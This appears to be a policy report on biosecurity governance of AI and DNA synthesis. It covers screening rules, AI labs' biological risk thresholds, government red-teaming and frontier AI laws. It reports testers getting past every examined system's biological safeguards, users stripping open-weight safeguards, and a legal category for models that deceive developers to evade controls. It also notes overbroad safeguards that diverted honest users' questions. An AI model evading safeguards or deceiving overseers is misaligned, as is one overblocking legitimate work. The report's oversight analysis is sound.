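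Screening requirements still differ widely. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers have no explicit duty to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, where governments have often not yet considered the issue. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires members to prevent biological weapons work at home, which offers one possible basis for action. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) discusses screening as a control measure in this context, although the convention itself does not mention it.

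American buying power may do more than diplomacy to spread screening requirements abroad. Hopkins suggests that foreign companies will adopt US requirements to keep their American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only in its own region would have no such incentive.

### Keeping up with AI-designed sequences

AI-designed sequences can weaken both DNA screening and export controls when these rely on lists. Governments and companies are responding by updating screening software, setting performance standards for it and testing it regularly.

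S. 3741 would let officials add sequences to the list provisionally through a fast procedure, which might include automatic scanning of the scientific literature. It would also have NIST develop prototype models that predict what a sequence does, so that screeners could judge a sequence by its likely function as well as its resemblance to known threats. NTI wants the law to specifically require tests with AI-designed sequences. Monrad and colleagues expect new screening algorithms to help, but think many current protocols may be inadequate without further fixes.

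Regular testing matters more than any particular repair, because a screener that performs well this year may not next year. The November policy calls for a review at least every four years. That is very slow compared with the pace of AI, so the policy's effectiveness will depend almost entirely on NIST updating its list, algorithm and tests between reviews. S. 3741's requirement of at least one review every two years would be better, though still not fast.

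Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept, watermarks AI-generated protein sequences and structures without impairing the proteins' function. A DNA supplier could then recognise the output of a participating model. But a watermark would not show that a protein is safe, and its absence would mean little while other models generate proteins without one. Watermarking could complement limits on the biology models themselves but could not replace screening.

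One of Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is that public information should not let a malicious buyer work out which suppliers might miss a dangerous order. NIST could therefore publish overall pass rates and give detailed test results only to the companies concerned and to regulators.

### Cost, privacy and coverage

Most of the cost of screening is staff. Software can check a sequence cheaply, but each false alarm takes up a trained employee's time and delays a customer. Large suppliers can spread staff costs over many orders. Hopkins identifies a risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out smaller rivals. Major suppliers' enthusiasm for a mandate is consistent with this concern and might even be a reason for it.

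The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, replies in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that uniform standards prevent capture and support innovation. Companies that screen orders carefully now compete with others that save money by skipping the checks, a problem the White House policy acknowledges in its preamble. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that a law would mostly require what responsible companies already do. However, *Competitive Compliance* draws on interviews with companies and scientists who had publicly supported legislation. Small suppliers that opposed it might have described the costs differently.

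Shared screening services and technical help should ease the burden on small firms. S. 3741 would also let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and would exempt plainly harmless products from customer checks. Laboratories would still have some extra work. Esvelt expects the November policy to create a very large workload for university biosafety officers, and federal agencies have not said who will pay for that work.

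Privacy is a harder problem for companies than for most academics, because an unpublished sequence may be the most valuable thing a start-up owns. Cryptographic methods can compare an order with a list without revealing the order in readable form, which makes a shared system for detecting split orders more acceptable. S. 3741 would protect customer information from public records requests, but it has much less detail on how long the shared system could keep the data or what else the government could do with them. Congress could address most of the privacy objection by writing limits on both into the bill.

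Coverage is the most serious of the three objections, because the November policy binds only buyers who take federal money. Once suppliers have a screening system, they may screen all their customers, as Esvelt hopes, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for one. S. 3741 would close this gap within the United States. It would not cover foreign suppliers without American customers, and older benchtop machines would probably need separate rules.

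Because coverage is incomplete, screening should not be the only safeguard, but even a partial system makes misuse harder and leaves records for investigators. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for hospitals to prepare for pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) also treats screening as one part of prevention, and has separate chapters on detection, attribution and response. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both targets, some suppliers would still miss dangerous orders.

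## Company risk thresholds, government testing and limits on biology models

Developers of frontier models can act against biological misuse while a user is still asking questions, earlier than DNA suppliers, who can act only once someone places an order. Several developers have written policies that define a level of biological capability they consider worrying. They test each new model, decide whether it has reached that level, add safeguards if it has, and publish a report. Laws in some places now require parts of this process, but the companies still set their own thresholds. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.4 in July, a voluntary framework.

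### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report it published with the model. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers non-novel weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

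The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could complete the whole project using the model in place of the world's few leading specialists. The lack of such experts is now the main obstacle.

Anthropic runs many of its tests on a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Mythos 5.1 did very well on most of the automated tests but had mixed results on one about DNA synthesis screening. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 0.22. On a task in predicting and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic judged that it matched the best of 57 skilled people who had attempted the task since 2018.

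Biology experts who worked through misuse scenarios with the model were less impressed, giving its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A score of 4 means that it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet rated a model that highly. Reviewers also found that some figures the model stated confidently were guesses.

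Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. One exercise provides some evidence against this conclusion. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, gave teams of biologists 16 hours with the model to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The best team of generalists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure, and graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic agrees with the evaluator that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, which comes close to what CB-2 describes. But the teams produced only a written plan, and the specialists were not among the few world-leading experts that the threshold refers to.

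### The decisions on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic has not proved that its models reach CB-1, but it finds the question hard to answer with full confidence, so it errs toward more protection by assuming that they do.

Anthropic has not extended the presumption to CB-2. In June it placed Mythos 5 below that threshold, though it described the judgement as much less clear than earlier ones and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also added stricter biological safeguards that the decision did not require and has applied them to later models, including Opus 5.5, so the formal decision has mattered less in practice than it might have.

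Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed the decision. Anthropic defines CB-2 in words, and no single test score settles whether a model meets the definition.

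Some of the safeguards stop dangerous answers as the model produces them, some find and repair weaknesses in the first group, and others protect the model's weights from theft. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company also offers the same model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is less restricted.

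When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a biology question, a less capable model answered it instead. This affected honest users, even those asking everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these substitutions by about 85% in testing. Such a large reduction two months after launch suggests that the original safeguards were far too broad, though it was reasonable to err on the side of caution with a model the company was unsure about.

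### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Hold back deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
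| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | Apply safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Secure the weights, and approve a written case that the risk is acceptable before general release |

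OpenAI's High threshold resembles CB-1, and the first half of its Critical threshold resembles CB-2. The comparison with 2021 is sensible because if OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

The required responses are vaguer than the thresholds, because "sufficiently" and "acceptable" leave the company to decide how much protection is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, approves of the general direction of OpenAI's misuse safeguards but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the decision.

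OpenAI also takes precautions when it is unsure what a model can do. It has treated some models as High in biology since July 2025, starting with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. More recently, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model, but this was in cybersecurity, not biology.

### What government testers add

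The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology ministry, also relies on voluntary access. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including on biology, before its release in October 2024.

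Government testers' main advantage over private testers is classified knowledge. A company's biologists know the published literature, but officials may also know what held back past state weapons programmes and what hostile groups are trying now. CAISI can draw on a task force that includes the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Government testers can build a test on classified knowledge and tell the developer only the result. This protects secrets, but outsiders have to take the result on trust.

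Government testers also try to defeat the companies' safeguards so that the companies can fix them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. The UK institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but that doing so had become much harder. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

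Neither body can stop a release. A company may refuse them access or release a model despite their findings, and the UK institute has always said that it is not a regulator. Governments have other means, however. In June 2026, an export-control letter concerning cyberattacks, not biology, led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned with a new safeguard that blocks the technique behind the government's concern in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

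### Models trained on biological data

Company frameworks mostly cover general-purpose models. Universities, non-profit institutes and small companies build many of the leading biology models, and few of these developers have a safety team or a policy with thresholds. The Arc Institute led the work on Evo 2, and David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington has produced widely used protein design tools. Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, is unusual in building both kinds of model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

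Many of these models are open because researchers want to check each other's results and adapt a model to the organism they study, and because much of the training data comes from public databases. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code, more than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. The company released the code that November and gave academics the weights on request. This made AlphaFold 3 an early example of controlled access, although the motive seems to have been largely commercial.

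A developer can leave the most dangerous material out of a model's training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, and the model performs poorly on those viruses as a result. This also makes it less useful for research on vaccines and antiviral drugs. Users may be able to undo the exclusion, because they can alter an open model after its release.

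Other proposals would control access to biological data. In February 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins and other universities proposed Biosecurity Data Levels in *Science*, modeled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use a small part of it, such as new measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread. The proposal is most promising for unpublished data, since officials cannot recall public databases that people have already copied. Such measurements are also expensive to produce, so a few funders could impose the rule as a condition of their grants.

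The Nuclear Threat Initiative favours managed access, in which the developer of a risky biology model bases each user's access on their identity and purpose. Vetted users could work with the model on a controlled server without receiving its weights. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a similar programme for its own models, aimed at trusted developers of biological defences.

A researcher at a famous university will pass vetting easily, while one at a small institute in a poorer country may wait months. A university laboratory with one software engineer can't pay for vetting, so governments that want managed access will probably have to run a shared service. They could start with the few models that pose the most risk, because most biology models have no obvious use in a weapon.

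### Companies that judge themselves

A developer loses money if it declares its own model too dangerous to release. It also writes the definition of "too dangerous", chooses the tests and can change both. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since February 2026, beginning with a complete rewrite that dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

Anthropic made the change most relevant to biology on 26 May, when it revised CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", whereas the new wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes this as a clarification. Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if the model had no safeguards. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2,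 which would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording. The timing shows why a company should not be the only judge of such a change, even though the new definition may well describe the danger better.

Earlier lapses were smaller. Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. It argued, plausibly, that rushing makes tests worse. A regulator might also have accepted this argument, but the company would have had to persuade it.

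A more serious gap came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not been running on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The information came from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), so the duty to publish did some good. Outsiders would probably not have discovered the gap otherwise. The visible consequence for the company was some bad press.

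The companies reply that they are becoming easier to check. Anthropic keeps past versions of its policy online and has marked the changes in each update since the February rewrite. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Parra-Orlandoni (2026) reports in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* that Anthropic began embedding outside evaluators in September and wants governments to be able to block dangerous deployments.

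These are real improvements, but outside review has not covered every subject equally. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated AI research, but not the part on biology. MCNAIR assessed the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, but relied on public evidence. It pointed out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need many hours of human work, so few outsiders could repeat them.

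OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even under these conditions, the least careful developer could lead others to lower their standards.

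### A jump that the tests might miss

Each recent model has been modestly better than the last, and each time Anthropic has found the same weaknesses and reached the same decision. Mowshowitz expects that some model will eventually be a much larger improvement, or that somebody will work out how to get around the models' weaknesses. He doubts that the present method would detect either in advance.

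In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that time-limited tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. It also reports that even experienced scientists find it hard to get the most out of a model. If so, a 16-hour exercise measures what people can do with a model they have barely learned to use, while actual users will have months to improve.

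The company responds by leaving a margin. It tests several versions of a model during training, watches the trend and adds safeguards before it believes a threshold has been crossed. It can also keep testing the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system to look for weaknesses in its protections against biological weapons, a goal it had set itself and declared complete in October, ahead of schedule.

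Monitoring after release offers another chance to notice a jump. Anthropic (2026) describes biological misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including misuse by the working scientists who had got round its safeguards. None of the biological cases involved the Fable or Mythos models. The stricter protection on those models may explain this, but they were available for only part of the period.

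The margin works well as long as the company controls the model. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability can restrict it for every user the same day, as the June shutdown showed.

### Weights that anyone can download

None of these measures works once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't restore them. A closed model's safeguards therefore only delay misuse until an open model of similar ability appears. Until then, developers of open models could decide what to leave out of them, and governments could extend DNA screening.

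Some developers test for the worst case before they release a model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff trained a version to be as capable in biology as they could make it and concluded that it did not reach the High threshold. This is the right test for an open release because it assumes safeguards will fail. The result is still reliable only if OpenAI's staff are at least as skilled as anyone who later tries the same thing.

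The UK institute and the research group EleutherAI have worked on a more durable protection, removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted considerable efforts to teach them the missing material. However, filtering does not protect against a user who already has the information, and nobody can require a developer in another country to do it. The critics are mostly right about open weights, though the institutes have a promising line of research.

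### No threshold for military escalation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no threshold for military escalation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar risks, along with AI research. A manipulation threshold might apply to a model that could spread large numbers of convincing falsehoods during a crisis, but it would not cover a model that gives a general bad advice.

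Among company risk thresholds, Anthropic's come nearest to covering military escalation. One concerns AI that could dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power, with weapons development given as an example. It covers how quickly a state could gain new weapons, but not how a model behaves once two states are in a crisis.

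Escalation is harder to define as a capability. A model needs no special skill to recommend a missile strike, and the danger depends on who asks, how much time they have and whether they trust the answer. Companies mostly deal with military use through their contracts, but they could also measure part of the risk. Payne's simulated crises suggest that a deadline can make a previously restrained model escalate. Before supplying a model to a defence ministry, a developer could run similar simulations with different deadlines and stakes, and agree in advance on how large a change in behaviour would delay delivery. It would also need human officers to take part in the same simulations for comparison.

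## Laws that bind developers of advanced AI models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first wrote risk frameworks voluntarily. California and the European Union now require large developers of frontier models to have a framework and follow it, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require each company to decide how much biological help from a model is too much, write that limit down and keep to it, because none of them sets the limit itself.

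### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest model rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Roughly, these are models capable enough to harm public health, safety or society across the EU market, where the harm could spread through the many products built on them. The act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

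A developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The same duties apply to foreign companies that put models on the EU market and to developers that publish their models' weights.

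The act mentions biological weapons only in its preamble. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to examine four risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. CBRN risk covers making an attack easier for malicious actors and making its effects worse. The company defines tiers of risk in advance, tests the model against them and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must reduce the risk before going ahead. It must normally use independent evaluators, and must give the AI Office a report on the model by release.

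Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. The Code lets each company set its own risk tiers and define acceptable risk, so the resulting frameworks look much like the ones companies already had. The main difference is that an official can now read a company's reasoning and reject it.

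These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. By early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against any model developer, but four months is too short to conclude much from that.

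### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. It defines foundation models as broadly trained, general in output and adaptable to many tasks. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a CBRN weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its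 developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion is sensible, but much of a model's uplift comes from finding and combining scattered facts, and lawyers could dispute at length whether the combined answer was already public.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

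Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

SB 53's most useful provision may be the one that prohibits large developers from violating their own frameworks. It makes a promise in a voluntary policy enforceable, at least until the company changes it. A developer that materially changes a biological threshold must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's consent. Developers can also reduce their legal exposure by making fewer or weaker commitments.

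SB 53 is also weak on detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law gives the state no power to test a model.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantial rewrite of it in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version adopts the computing and revenue thresholds in California's law and much of that law's wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

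New York sets a stricter deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second trigger, a company could put off the deadline by prolonging its own investigation. As in California, an imminent danger to life shortens the limit to 24 hours.

The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules without new legislation. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the act, allows a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its required share. The statement identifies the company and its major owners. Filing registers the company but does not constitute safety approval. The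 office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

New York opened its AI safety registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a special unit on 17 November to enforce the act. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

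### China's rules

China's main binding rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures on generative AI services, date from August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, this process works much like an approval. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that opposes government vetting of models, says Beijing holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

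The measures ban content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism or violence. This presumably covers instructions for a biological weapon, but the measures do not name such weapons. A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee does, telling providers to pay attention to the risk that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, warns that extremists could acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI, and recommends keeping sensitive data from these fields out of training. The framework is guidance, so it is not illegal for a developer to ignore this advice.

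The table puts the six questions to the binding rules.

| Question | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, and chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | The same groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public |
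| What triggers it? | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | Offering the service |
| What does it require? | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | A published framework, model reports, incident reports | The same, plus registration | Lawful content; for many services, an assessment and filing |
| Who checks? | The AI Office, with access to the model | The attorney general, without testing powers | A state office and the attorney general | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
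| What does a breach cost? | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws |
| Where does it fail? | Specialised biology models; companies choose their own risk tiers | Dangerous test results that have caused no harm | The same | Models for research or for users abroad |

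### What binds developers in Washington

No federal statute sets safety duties for developers of frontier models. They are still subject to general criminal law and to export controls, which the administration applied to Anthropic in June. The Brennan Center (2026) said the "chaotic" restriction on Fable 5 might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, also from June, set up a framework under which companies may submit models for government review. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), officials have at most 30 days for a review, which focuses on a model's hacking abilities and other national security matters. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one, because the president would have needed authority from an existing or new statute.

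The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. HSF Kramer mentions reports that officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, which supports that description. A company that had just seen the government restrict a rival's models would hesitate to refuse such a request. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone examines biological risks.

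In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a White House accord. They agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

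### The dispute over state laws

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could cover all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed,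 but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

The sponsors then narrowed it in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation says the act would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while generally leaving states in charge of how people use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with another override of state law. None of these proposals became law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills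 Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

By December, the leading proposals no longer included provisions to override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

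The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, and would require models to meet government standards. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

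The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability clause fits an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers better than a chatbot whose user deliberately misuses its advice, so it might do little about biological misuse. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to begin.

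Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, as Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Like the DNA screening bills, all three will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass them by early January.

### When a test finds dangerous biological help

A hypothetical Californian company has $2 billion in annual revenue, sells in Europe and New York, and has signed the EU Code. On 11 January 2027, three weeks before the planned release of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, its testers find that the model can guide a person with modest training through most of a dangerous biological project.

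Under the AI Act, the company should already have notified the Commission, because training the model took more than 10^25 operations. It does not have to file an incident report, because the finding is not a serious incident. But it must assess and reduce the risk, and under the Code it cannot go ahead while the risk remains unacceptable by its own criteria. It must send its report to the AI Office by the release on 1 February.

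In California, SB 53 does not require the company to report the discovery. A report would be due within 15 days, by 26 January, only if the discovery were a critical safety incident, and the law limits that term to actual harm, with one exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The company must still apply the safeguards its framework promises and publish a summary of the assessment by the release date, with any redactions needed for public safety. If employees already use the model, the company's next summary on internal use should reflect any assessment of the risk from that use.

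New York's 72-hour limit does not apply either, for the same reason. The company must already have registered, and must publish the same summary on release. Federal law requires nothing specific to the finding, though the company could voluntarily give government testers access. China's measures would apply only if the company offered the model to the public there. It would then have to stop any illegal output that appeared in use promptly, correct the model and inform the authorities.

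The first firm deadline for telling the public may therefore be release day. If the company shelves the model, the public may never hear about it. The June federal draft would have handled this differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm.

Suppose the company releases the model and somebody uses its help in an attack that kills four people. If the model led to a death, even indirectly, the Code requires the company to file an initial report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. The state laws are less clear, because the relevant category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and they define catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the company spots a user who is still preparing an attack, even the 24-hour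 rules may not apply, since they too depend on a critical safety incident. A law about catastrophic risk ought to require the company to call the police in that case, though most companies would surely do so anyway.

### What the thresholds miss

Training Evo 2, the open biology model, took only 2% of the American states' computing threshold and 20% of the European one. A larger successor might still fall outside all these laws, because they cover only models with general abilities. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 far exceeds 10^23 operations, but it generates DNA sequences, so it does not meet the second condition. The Commission's power to designate smaller models also covers only general-purpose ones.

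Revenue thresholds exclude much of the same field, since few of the institutes and small companies that build biology models have annual revenue near $500 million. A university might have that much revenue, but not a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The June federal draft lowered the revenue limit to $50 million but applied it to every frontier developer, so a well-funded start-up with almost no sales could have trained a very large model without falling under any of its rules.

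The laws also cover changes after release poorly. California counts a developer's later training towards the model's computing total. But under the Commission's guidelines, someone who downloads and modifies an open model usually becomes a provider only after using about a third as much computing as the original training took, and removing the model's safeguards takes comparatively little.

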